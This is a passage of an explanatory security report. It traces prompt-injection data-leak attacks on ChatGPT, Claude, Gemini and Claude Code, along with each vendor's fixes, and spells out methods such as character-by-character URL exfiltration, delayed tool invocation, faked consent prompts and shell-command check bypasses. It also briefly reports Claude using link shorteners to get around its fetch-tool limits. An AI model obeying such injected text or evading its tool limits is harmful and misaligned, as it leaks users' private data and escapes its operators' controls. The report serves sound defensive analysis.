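OpenAI's first fix came in December 2023. Rehberger noticed it the day after he demonstrated the theft live on a volunteer, and described it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. ChatGPT's web app now used an OpenAI server to check whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. The server rejected a test address that contained an email address, but some images from arbitrary sites still loaded, and OpenAI did not publish the server's criteria. Willison (2023) called the fix "a bit weird", since OpenAI could have blocked all outside images instead of checking each one.

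The iPhone app did not have the check. Each app had to query the server itself, so OpenAI needed to add the check to every app separately. Rehberger suggested running it on OpenAI's servers instead, which would cover all the apps. He also tried putting one image online for each letter and digit. Nine of the 36 loaded, which was enough to send "hi" to his server in two requests. He called this a limited success because the method was slow, leaked very little and was easier to notice. He proposed that OpenAI limit it further by capping the number of images in each answer.

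A larger gap was that the check trusted some sites where an attacker could read the logs. One was a cloud storage service on which anyone can open an account. Similar leaks through approved domains have affected several companies' products. Rehberger reported this and other bypasses in October 2024 and presented some of his findings at the Black Hat Europe conference that year. Some of the bypasses still worked when he published Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* in 2025. He had asked OpenAI about them several times over the previous month and received no update.

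Meanwhile, ChatGPT had gained a feature that put information about the user's recent conversations into the model's input, so an exploit could now expose earlier chats as well as the current one. Around August 2025, OpenAI added protections that stopped the attacks from Black Hat and those Rehberger had published that summer. This was more than two years after his original report and about ten months after he reported the bypasses.

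### ShadowLeak and the ban on altering addresses

On September 18, 2025, the security firm Radware published an attack on ChatGPT that worked when a user connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* identifies the target as Deep Research, ChatGPT's agent for long research tasks. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text. When the user asked for a summary of the day's mail, the agent read the instructions, gathered names and other details from the mailbox, and opened a URL on the attacker's site that contained those details.

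In Rehberger's exploit, the user's browser made the request, and the 2023 check ran in the app just before it did. In this attack, the request came from OpenAI's servers while the agent was working, and neither the address nor the data passed through the user's app. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) points out that a company monitoring its own network therefore also had no sign that data had left.

The attack succeeded about half the time with a simple instruction, and considerably more often when Radware made the request sound urgent and chose an address that looked like part of a human resources compliance check. Because success depended partly on how well the attacker could deceive the model, a fixed rule about addresses was attractive.

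OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that under the new rule, ChatGPT could open an address only exactly as it had received it, even when explicitly told to add something. This rule was much broader than a fix against one email because it covered every exploit that relied on writing private text into an address, but the attacker could still supply the addresses.

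### ZombieAgent

On September 26, 2025, eight days after Radware published ShadowLeak, its researcher Zvika Babo reported a way around the ban. His attack email listed one address for each letter and digit and one for the space. The hijacked model found the private information and spelled it out by opening the addresses in order, without altering any of them. To keep the characters in the right order, Babo also prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the message. With 36 letters and digits, a ten-character message needs 360 addresses, which a short script can generate almost instantly. Three days after the first report, Radware sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack with a 100% success rate.

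The ban had still reduced how much a request could carry. The table shows how many requests are needed to leak two pieces of data, assuming both contain only lowercase letters and digits and the requests arrive in order.

| What the model can do | Addresses prepared in advance | Requests for a six-character code | Requests for a 1,000-character email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text into an address | None | 1 | 1 |
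| Choose one address per character | 36 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Choose one address per pair of characters | 1,296 | 3 | 500 |
| Choose one address per group of three | 46,656 | 2 | 334 |

Stealing a long email this way takes so many requests that the attack would probably fail or attract attention, but stealing a login code takes only six requests. The ban was therefore useful for protecting documents but weak for passwords, names and account numbers. Attackers can speed up the leak by preparing more addresses, but the number they need grows very quickly.

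OpenAI had also added rules to stop a single attack from continuing into later chats. The rules covered Connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, and Memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. Once a chat had used a connector, ChatGPT could not use Memory in that chat. It also could not open an attacker's address stored in Memory. Babo found that ChatGPT could still read Memory first and use a connector afterwards. A malicious file could therefore plant a standing instruction in Memory to find a certain email and obey it before answering the user. The email supplied the addresses, so they didn't have to be stored in Memory.

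He also showed that an attacker could change a medical history stored in Memory and cause ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No restriction on links would prevent this attack, because it doesn't need to send any data out of ChatGPT.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after Babo's first report. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that ChatGPT stopped freely opening links from emails and began checking whether each link appeared in a well-known public index.

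Rehberger had published the idea behind ZombieAgent, in the form of his two-letter leak, in December 2023, 21 months before Babo's report. His version loaded images in the web app and Babo's opened pages from OpenAI's servers, but in both the model sent information by choosing among existing addresses. Variant analysis could have found this weakness before OpenAI released its ban on altering addresses. The obvious test of such a ban is whether a model can still leak information without altering an address, and Rehberger had already shown that it can.

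OpenAI may have known about the method and considered it too slow to matter. That would have been more reasonable in 2023, when only a quarter of Rehberger's images loaded and they appeared on the user's screen. The method was much more practical by 2025, because an agent could open many pages on OpenAI's servers while the user waited for a summary.

### The public-index rule

On January 28, 2026, OpenAI described a general rule for deciding which addresses ChatGPT and its agents may open automatically. Under the rule, OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It had considered using a list of trusted sites, but many reputable sites have links that immediately redirect visitors to another site, so an address that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about harmless pages, and users might learn to click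 through them without reading.

The rule works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it.
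4. If it isn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

According to Rehberger, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it in.

The crawler must collect addresses independently of users' chats. If a hijacked model writes text from a user's email into an address, the crawler is very unlikely to have found that address already, because it has no access to the email. If it collected addresses from chats, an attacker might be able to get a harmful one approved just by having ChatGPT encounter it.

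OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". Data can still leak if a user sees the warning and approves the address. OpenAI also says the rule doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or keep harmful instructions out of it, and describes the work as a continuing engineering problem, "not a one-time fix".

The guarantee covers private text in an address, but the model's choice of address can still leak information. Rehberger writes that OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. An attacker could still assign a letter or digit to each of 36 pages, if the crawler had already recorded them all. Rehberger thinks anyone with a fairly large website probably has enough indexed pages already. With thousands of pages, an attacker could assign whole words to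 some of them and leak more with each request. Rehberger had not tested the new rule recently, so this was a prediction based on his earlier work and OpenAI's description.

The index rule mainly makes an attack harder to prepare than it was under the ban on altering addresses. Each request can still carry a character or more, but the attacker can no longer invent addresses minutes before sending the email, because the pages have to be public long enough for the crawler to find them. Using a separate set of addresses for each position, as Babo did, would take 360 indexed pages for ten characters. OpenAI could also remove suspicious pages from its index, though an attacker who used ordinary blog posts might be hard to spot.

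Rehberger also suggested that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that reopening it would not send another request, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either restriction would interfere with spelling out a word that repeats a letter. Babo's separate sets of pages would get around both, but the attacker would need several times as many indexed pages.

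Rehberger called the new protection "a significant improvement" and said that attacks had become more complex, but that the problem was not solved. He worried, among other things, that some OpenAI developers might not know about the check and would build features without it. The company had already left the original check out of its iPhone and Mac apps.

### Claude's link-following permission

When Anthropic released a web fetch tool for developers in September 2025, it said in the documentation that Claude could not construct web addresses itself, but warned that some risk of leaks remained. Willison thought this restriction would block the common method of leaking private data by writing it into an address, and his test of the similar tool in the consumer app supported that.

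Ayush Paul, a software developer, worked out the consumer app's rule in more detail. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) explains that Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. This was stricter than the ban that ZombieAgent defeated, because addresses listed in an email would not have met any of those conditions. Claude was allowed to follow links so that it could move around a website as a person does.

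However, an attacker controls the links on their own website. Paul built a site where every page linked to a new page for each letter of the alphabet, and his server created the next set of pages as Claude followed the links. Claude could therefore spell out a name while every request obeyed the rule.

He still had to get Claude to do it. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a made-up loyalty program as suspicious. He succeeded with a coffee shop's website that had a fake security check, which said that AI assistants could enter if they identified the person they were working for. The site showed the check only to Claude, so a human visitor would have had trouble spotting the attack. Claude drew on its memory of Paul's past conversations and gave away his name, employer and hometown.

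dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 requests. Each page offered 27 links, the letters and a hyphen, so each request carried at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, for a total of roughly 143 bits. That is less than 20 bytes, but it was enough to identify Paul and answer some common security questions.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. Willison reported on July 15, 2026, that the company then removed Claude's permission to follow links on pages it had fetched. An attacker could have evaded a narrower fix, such as blocking links that differed by a single letter, by switching to whole words. Removing the permission stops both methods, but it also makes Claude less useful for reading manuals and other sites spread over several pages, unless a search returns each page or the user supplies the addresses.

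Claude can still open search results. An attacker could in principle publish a page for each letter, get search engines to list them all, and have Claude choose among the results. This would be much harder than Paul's attack, because he could create pages on demand. A similar leak remains under OpenAI's index rule. That rule would probably also have blocked Paul's attack, because a crawler could not have recorded his pages before they existed.

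The warning signs were already public. Anthropic's documentation had listed the link-following permission since September 2025, and Radware had published the character-by-character method in January 2026. If Anthropic did find the flaw before Paul, its analysis worked, but the company had not yet acted on the finding when he reported it.

Claude has also gotten around limits on its fetch tool with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to do this.

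### Whether the leak shrank or moved

The fixes reduced what an attacker could get from one request and eventually made attacks harder to prepare, though not by the same amount each time.

| Stage | What one request could carry | What the attacker had to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT before December 2023 | Any text that fits in an address | A server that keeps logs |
| ChatGPT with the first check | The same, if sent to an approved site | An account on an approved site |
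| ChatGPT with the ban on altering addresses | One choice from a list | A list of addresses, which a script can write |
| ChatGPT with the index rule | One choice from a list | Pages that the crawler has already recorded |
| Claude before July 2026 | One choice from a page of links | A site that creates pages on demand |
| Claude after July 2026 | At most one choice from the search results | Pages that a search will return |

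The ban on altering addresses reduced capacity the most, but Babo needed only a list to get around it. The index rule made attacks harder than the ban did. It has also held up best, since Rehberger's proposed bypass concerns a leak that OpenAI had already acknowledged.

A smaller leak can do as much harm as a larger one. In 2023, ChatGPT had access to little more than the current conversation. By 2025, it could also access past chats, stored memories and any services the user had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive. An attacker who could steal only a few characters at a time therefore had many more valuable things to choose from. OpenAI's restrictions probably gave the most protection to users with long confidential documents and the least to those with short passwords and codes in their mailboxes.

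dyb is more pessimistic, and lists six disclosures about Claude products between October 2025 and July 2026, each of which used a different exit channel. Anthropic closed them one at a time, while the number of possible channels, dyb argues, grows combinatorially as an agent gains tools. The list does show that closing one channel leaves others open. But it covers several products, including the coding tool Claude Code, so it isn't a record of six failures to fix the same thing. dyb also doesn't count the possible channels or show that they multiply so quickly. An agent with twice as many tools may simply have about twice as many ways to send data out.

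A more direct example of a leak moving elsewhere involves Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. The security firm Check Point found a way around the limit through a feature that previews web pages inside the app. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that these previews run in a sandbox, an isolated area meant to keep them away from the user's data and stop them from contacting outside sites without consent. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window from a preview, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups, so a page placed inside the preview could open one without the sandbox's restrictions.

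An attacker could deliver the exploit through a crafted prompt, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app, it could steal data without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026. A week before the details became public in November, another firm, Parameter Labs, described a different flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over a user's account.

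Check Point's bypass used an exit channel that the limits on requests did not cover, so it did not defeat the index rule or show that limiting requests was a bad idea. A vendor's list of exit channels therefore has to include features that people don't usually think of as web access, such as a pop-up window in a page preview.

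## Google's fixes to Gemini after the calendar-invite attacks

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) showed that an attacker could take over Google's Gemini assistants by sending the victim a calendar invitation. The hijacked assistant could open the windows of the victim's home or stream video from the victim's phone, so restricting web addresses would not have been enough. Google had already added several defenses before the paper came out. That same month, Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach reported a way around some of them.

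### What an invitation could do

Nassi and colleagues described 14 attack scenarios against the Gemini web and mobile apps and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. An attacker needed only the victim's email address to send instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. The instructions reached the model when the victim asked a routine question, such as what meetings were coming up.

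The scenarios fall into five threat classes.

| Threat class | What the hijacked assistant does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gives the user the attacker's output during the current conversation | Spam, phishing, abuse |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Saves false information for later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | Misuses the service that the hostile text came from | Deleting calendar events |
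| Automatic agent invocation | Uses a different service | Opening windows, turning on a boiler |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on the phone | Streaming video over Zoom, sending out emails through the browser |

Not all 14 attacks were new demonstrations. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues relied on earlier work by Johann Rehberger. They also included a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts, which they thought attackers could build by extending the email theft. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement on the paper, although the researchers had sent it videos of attacks working on their own accounts.

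### Instructions that wait for a reply

Gemini already had a safeguard that should have prevented the attack on the windows. A central model called the orchestrator takes the user's request and passes tasks to specialized agents for services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent could not start the home agent after reading a hostile invitation.

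However, the calendar agent's output, which included the invitation's title, went back to the orchestrator. The hostile text was an instruction for the orchestrator to open the windows the next time the user said something like "thanks". When the user did, the orchestrator treated the instruction as part of the user's latest request and started the home agent.

This technique is called delayed tool invocation, and Google had known about it for more than a year. Rehberger found it in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, the assistant would search for flights or hotels after reading hostile text, but it would not open the user's emails and documents. This restriction applied only to the response in which the assistant had read the hostile text, so an attacker could get past it by telling the assistant to act after the user's next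 message.

Rehberger told Google that month. He considered the impact limited because Google had closed the known way to send the data out, but he warned that it would be high if Gemini gained tools that could post or write content. Techzine reports that Google restricted links in Gemini's answers but took no further steps against delayed invocation, since nobody knew of another way to get data out. In December 2024, Rehberger reported that the same technique could plant false memories. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

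That rating may have been reasonable for one user's false memories, but it didn't account for what the same flaw would allow once Gemini had more tools, which by early 2025 included one that could control a boiler.

### The risk assessment

Nassi and colleagues scored each scenario with a method adapted from a car industry standard. The impact score is the highest rating among four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy). The likelihood score averages six factors, each rated from 0 to 3, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. They then used a table to combine the two scores into a risk level.

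| Scenario | Risk at the time | Risk with the proposed defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails, a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive output, turning on a boiler, controlling lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

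Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) were initially rated high risk or above, though the paper reports 73%. Most were rated "very likely" because someone with ordinary computing skills and a laptop could prepare the attack in less than a day.

The last column estimates the effect of a set of defenses that Nassi and colleagues proposed, not the effect of Google's fixes. One defense would stop the assistant from starting other agents after it had read outside material. Another would compare what the assistant would do with and without that material, and require the user's confirmation if the results differed.

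They assumed that bypassing all the defenses would take an AI expert, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of them and several months. Under those assumptions, the six factors total 7 and average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack counts as "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would raise all six medium risks to high. The improvement therefore depends heavily on a guess about how hard a bypass would be.

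### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Google on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. On June 13 it published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), which describes defenses at several stages between the user's request and Gemini's answer. Google had also trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks.

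Content classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognize malicious instructions, remove suspicious emails and files before Gemini uses them. Google also surrounds the remaining material with reminders for Gemini to follow the user's request and ignore any other instructions. If a defense blocks something, the user gets a notice with a link to an explanation.

Google also changed how Gemini handles links. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, and it removes links that Safe Browsing, Google's database of dangerous sites, identifies as suspicious. When Yair later tested Gemini, it refused to open sites that the database did not recognize. It appeared to refuse even safe sites if the address had parameters, the extra text that can carry data to the site.

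Other defenses restrict Gemini's actions. Google said in its full response to the paper that Gemini now widely requires the user's approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, other apps or household devices. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) adds that Google stopped hostile text from triggering a chain of tools and blocked delayed tool invocation.

Google says it tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks "along with numerous variations". It did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how different the variations were.

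### A new entry point

Yair's follow-up started with phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. Anyone who can send the victim a text, WhatsApp or Slack message can therefore add text to the model's input. Yair reused the format of the calendar attacks with minor adjustments, and the attack worked. SafeBreach doesn't say whether Google's classifiers were not checking notifications or failed to recognize a format that Google had already seen.

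At this stage the attacker could control what Gemini said but not the more sensitive tools. That was still enough for a convincing fraud, because Gemini could announce a message from the victim's manager that the manager had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know the manager's name, since Gemini could take a real sender's name from the other notifications. The victim might well be driving and unable to check the screen.

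SafeBreach calls this attack surface "effectively infinite", which is true of the number of possible senders. But all their messages reach Gemini through a single tool that reads notifications, so Google can check them in one place. Users can also keep these messages from Gemini by turning off its access to notifications, according to The Hacker News.

When Yair tried to open the windows with the old delayed instruction, Gemini refused every time. Google's fix worked against the technique it was built to stop, even though the instruction came from a notification instead of a calendar invitation. SafeBreach doesn't say how many attempts Yair made.

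### How the check mistook a reply for consent

Yair then looked for cases in which Gemini would still open the windows. It opened them if the user asked directly, or if the user said yes to a question from Gemini about opening them, even when hostile text had triggered the question. From this trial and error, he concluded that a check was probably comparing the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether the action made sense as a response. Google has not published how the check works.

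A check like this works only if the user understands everything in Gemini's output. Yair found two ways to bypass it. Gemini could ask for permission in a language the user didn't speak and then ask something harmless in the user's language. It could also put the request in text that the voice assistant displayed but did not read aloud. In both cases the user answered the harmless question, and the check treated the "yes" as permission to open the windows. Combining the two methods made the attack more reliable and harder to notice.

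SafeBreach calls this fake context alignment. A hijacked model writes the question, and the check then relies on that question as evidence of what the user agreed to. Asking users for confirmation is a sensible response to prompt injection, but it only helps if they know what they are confirming.

Voice assistants make the trick easier. Gemini turns on the microphone after it asks a question, so the user has a natural reason to answer. In a typed conversation, the user could see the foreign sentence or the silent link on the screen just before replying.

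### What the attacker got back

SafeBreach reports that Yair reproduced almost all the effects of the calendar attacks. He controlled windows, lights and a boiler, opened web pages that revealed the victim's location, and made a phone join a Zoom call with its camera on.

The Zoom attack also had to get past the link check. Safe Browsing rates a site by its record, and Yair found that almost any harmless site is eventually classified as safe. An attacker can build a good record and then make the site redirect visitors to a Zoom meeting. Gemini followed the redirect without asking the user. Redirects like this are partly why OpenAI's later index rule for ChatGPT doesn't depend on a site's reputation. Yair used SafeBreach's own web address to show the attack, but he set the test phone to load it from a local server, so the real site never redirected anyone.

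SafeBreach's examples do not include attacks that put emails or meeting titles in a web address to send them to an attacker's site, which had been among the most serious calendar attacks. Google's restriction on parameters may have stopped them. If so, that narrower rule kept working after the broader check on consent had failed.

Yair also achieved lasting effects that he had not managed in his earlier work. He got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which is tied to the Google account and so affects the user's other devices. He then got it to schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. Such a task could let an attacker deliver new instructions each day without waiting for the user to ask about messages. Google seemed to have protected these features more strictly against delayed instructions, but the protection still accepted what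 looked like a clear "yes".

The follow-up shows that Nassi and colleagues overestimated how difficult a bypass would be, at least for the defenses Google used. Yair worked without knowing how the check was built, and his account doesn't mention any special equipment. If the likelihood score is recalculated for an attacker with an ordinary laptop and no inside knowledge, and the other four factors stay the same, the average rises from 1.17 to 1.83, which counts as "likely". The risk for attacks with a critical impact then goes from medium to very high. The follow-up doesn't show that the researchers' own proposals would have failed, because Google's defenses were different.

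Yair reported the bypass on August 17, 2025. Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the attacks on June 3, 2026. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

Neither SafeBreach nor The Hacker News mentions a change to the consent check. If Google left it unchanged, the flaw still exists and the classifier is blocking attackers from reaching it. An attacker who found wording the classifier missed could then use the same trick again.

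### A request that looked ordinary

*Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, by Miggo, another security firm, describes an attack that got past Google's detection. Miggo put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, worded as a plausible request from a user. Gemini was to summarize the meetings on a certain day, put the summary in a new calendar event and tell the user that the time was free. Google was using a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but nothing in the wording looked like an attack.

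The instructions took effect when the victim asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini gave a harmless answer and created the event. On many company calendars the attacker could see that event and read the summary, including details of private meetings.

The calendar was both the entry point and the exit channel, so Google's link checks didn't matter. Miggo doesn't mention Gemini asking for confirmation before it created the event. Google had cited deleting an event as an example of an action that might need approval, probably because deletion is more obviously harmful. But a new event can leak data if other people can see it.

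Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*. Miggo's account became public on January 19, 2026, the date of a report by SiliconANGLE (2026), but the account doesn't include the test dates. Its example refers to Saturday, July 19, which fits 2025. The attack may therefore have worked only before the November classifier update, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier worked after the update.

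Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a different way to leak data. Google had restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but a hijacked Gemini could still put the user's saved information and location in a web address and open it with its own browsing tool. Those restrictions covered what Gemini displayed, but the browsing tool sent the data without displaying anything.

SafeBreach and Miggo both sell security products, so they have a reason to make existing defenses look inadequate. Google confirmed both firms' findings, which is good evidence that the flaws existed. The firms' broader conclusions need more caution because SafeBreach calls current mitigations "insufficient" without reporting how often Yair's final attack succeeded, and Miggo gives no success rate either. A video of a successful attack doesn't show whether it works every time or once in 50 attempts.

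### Wording, entry points and logic

These attacks are all variants, because each depends on Gemini obeying text from a stranger. They differ in what the attacker had to change.

| Attack | Wording | Entry point | Logic of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked messages from contacts | Minor adjustments | Notifications instead of invitations | No check on actions to get past |
| Opening windows after a false "yes" | Rewritten to create the misleading question | Notifications | Gemini's question counted even if the user had not understood or heard it |
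| Opening Zoom through a redirect | Rewritten in the same way | Notifications | The link check judged the first site and ignored where it led |
| Leaking meetings through a new event | An ordinary request | An invitation's description instead of its title | No new gap reported |

Reworded variants are the hardest for Google to eliminate. Miggo's text made a request that a real user might make, so a classifier that blocked everything similar would also block useful requests. The classifier would need to detect that the request came from an invitation rather than the user.

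A new entry point is easier to handle. Google knows which tools bring outside text into Gemini and can apply the same classifier to all of them, though it has to remember to include each new tool. Checks on actions need less upkeep because they can apply wherever the text came from. This is probably why the old delayed instruction failed even when it arrived in a notification.

Gaps in logic are easier to describe precisely. Google's first rule blocked sensitive tools for one response, so Rehberger delayed his attack until the next one. The later check accepted a "yes" to whatever Gemini had just asked, so Yair changed the question. In each case, Google could write a rule that would stop every attack using the same gap, whatever its wording. For example, ordinary software could display a fixed description of the action and wait for the user to press a button, so that the model could not alter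 the question. Retraining a classifier on Yair's messages does less, because attacks that the classifier doesn't recognize can still use the gap.

### How Google handles new attacks

Google doesn't claim that its defenses are complete. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". He describes a process that resembles variant analysis.

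Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one, and record the technique and the harm. A system called Simula then generates variants, some of which Google uses to retrain its classifiers and others it keeps for testing. Google also runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defense to measure how much the defense helps.

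Google also has a faster option than retraining. Gavish says a central system controls the policies for confirmations, links and chains of tools, and staff can change them through simple configuration updates. He calls some of these changes "point fixes", such as blocking text that matches a set pattern. The wider process is meant to produce more general fixes afterwards.

How much broader the protection is depends on the variants. If Simula had started from the original calendar attacks, it could probably have produced many other ways of telling Gemini to wait for the word "thanks". It is less clear that Simula would have produced an attack in which the user agrees to a question they never heard, since Yair found that attack only by studying the new check. Keeping some generated examples for testing doesn't solve this problem, because they come from the same known attacks as the training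 examples. Gavish reports that the success rate of attacks has fallen but gives no figures, either for variants of known attacks or for attacks new to Google.

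## Command and file checks in the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run commands. As part of its protection against a hijacked model, ordinary code checks each command or file before the agent uses it. Researchers can study that code because they have a copy, and Anthropic has published advisories about many of its flaws. That makes Claude Code's fixes easier to classify than those for Gemini, whose consent check Google has not described. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had similar flaws.

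### Why some commands run without approval

A coding agent works through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A shell command can do almost anything the developer can do, such as deleting a project, copying the keys to a company's servers or installing software. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code therefore could read files freely at launch but had to ask before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who could read and judge a command.

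Within weeks, Anthropic's data showed signs of approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is not well prepared to notice a hostile one.

Claude Code reduces the number of approval requests by exempting commands that it classifies as read-only, such as ones that print text, sort lines or search files. A hijacked agent can therefore run these commands without the developer's approval. Many of the programs behind them are decades old and have obscure features that write files or start other programs. If the check for read-only commands overlooks one of those features, an attacker can write text that gets the agent to use it to run any command on the developer's computer.

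### How a check can disagree with the shell

The check examines a command as a line of text, but the shell changes that line before running it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and splits the result into words. It may also run a smaller command inside the line and insert the output. The program named in the line then interprets its options, which are extra words that change what it does. A check that compares the original line with a set of patterns can therefore approve one command while the shell runs another.

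In *GuardFall*, the security company Adversa AI tested 11 open-source agents for this problem and found that ten left a way for hostile commands to reach the shell. Three had pattern checks that the researchers defeated, and two had better checks with smaller gaps. The others either had no such check or ran commands in an isolated container that users could turn off.

The attacks also worked only if the model complied and no human had to approve the action. In the live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but issued the same command when a project's build instructions made it look routine.

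Continue, the one agent that did well, first splits the line into words as the shell would. It then looks for variables, examines any command nested inside another, and checks whether the output goes to a program that would execute it. None of 21 attempted bypasses ran without permission. But in Continue's command-line version with automatic approval turned on, 18 of 24 hostile commands ran or would have run. The check still marked those commands as needing permission, but the automatic mode ignored the result.

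### Eight bypasses in Claude Code

*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to make Claude Code run arbitrary commands without the user's approval. RyotaK, an engineer at the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security, began investigating after he saw Claude Code run a command that he had not approved. Claude Code had a list of programs exempt from approval and, for many of them, a blocklist of dangerous options. Each of the eight methods got around these checks.

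| Type of gap | Bypasses | What the check did | What the program or shell did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten options | 3 | Blocked some dangerous options | Accepted others that could start a program or write a file |
| Abbreviations | 1 | Blocked an option's full name | Accepted a shortened form of the same name |
| Built-in instructions | 1 | Examined the options given to a text editor | Ran a command contained in the editing instructions |
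| Differing interpretation | 2 | Took a word as harmless text or as an option's value | Treated that word as a program to run, or split it into several words |
| Shell expansion | 1 | Looked for a forbidden sequence of characters | Built the sequence from separate variables and executed it |

The first forgotten option belonged to a program for reading manuals. The check on that program blocked the options that choose a different viewer, but missed another that does much the same for HTML pages.

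Adding the missing options would have fixed the first three bypasses, but not the two caused by differing interpretation. In one of those two, the check assumed that every option was followed by a value. One option took no value, so the check mistook the name of the program that would run for that option's value and approved a harmless name later in the command.

GitLab's advisory on RyotaK's eight bypasses, *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), gives them a single CVE number and a severity of 8.8 out of 10. It mentions only short options and one shell variable, so someone who read only the advisory would not learn about most of the bypasses.

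### From a blocklist to an allowlist

In version 1.0.93, Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist rather than just adding the missing entries. An exempt program could then run without approval only if Claude Code recognized its options as safe.

An allowlist is safer than a blocklist when a developer forgets an option. Suppose a program has 30 options, four of them dangerous. A blocklist that names only three of the four leaves an attacker one way in. If the developer instead allows 20 of the 26 safe options, the omissions cause some unnecessary approval requests but no security hole. Abbreviated names for dangerous options also require approval, because they aren't on the allowlist.

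Adam Chester of the security firm SpecterOps examined a later version, 2.0.25, in October 2025. He found that, for many programs, it listed the safe options and recorded whether each one takes a value, and what kind. This addresses the mistaken assumption about values. But *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) describes a weakness in how that version handled sed, a program that edits text according to short instructions.

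Claude Code had an allowlist for sed's options, but it still used patterns to look for dangerous editing instructions. These instructions form a small language, and the patterns did not match every instruction that writes to a file. Chester used this gap to write to a file that the shell runs whenever it starts, which let him execute commands. To him, this part of the check felt like an afterthought compared with the others. He contacted Anthropic on October 24, and it released a fix a week later.

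Chester's method also shows why one weakness in a check like this matters more than a low attack success rate might suggest. He found the function that decides whether a command needs approval and called it directly, so he could try many commands without waiting for the model. He also blocked the reports that Claude Code sends to Anthropic about failed checks. An attacker can do the same on his own machine and then use a command he knows will pass the pattern check. The attacker still has to get the victim's model to issue the command, and Claude Code also asked a smaller model to look for signs of an injected command.

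### Advisories before and after the change

The following table lists advisories on Claude Code's command and path checks in the order of the versions that fixed them, because publication dates would give a misleading order. For example, version 1.0.105 was out by September 10, 2025, so Anthropic must have fixed RyotaK's bypasses before then, but the advisory on them did not appear until December 3. Most of the details come from stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a running list of the product's published flaws.

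None of the advisory descriptions links its flaw to an earlier one, so the last column is a judgment based on those descriptions and the researchers' accounts.

| Fixed in | Advisory and publication month | What the check missed | Relation to earlier flaws |
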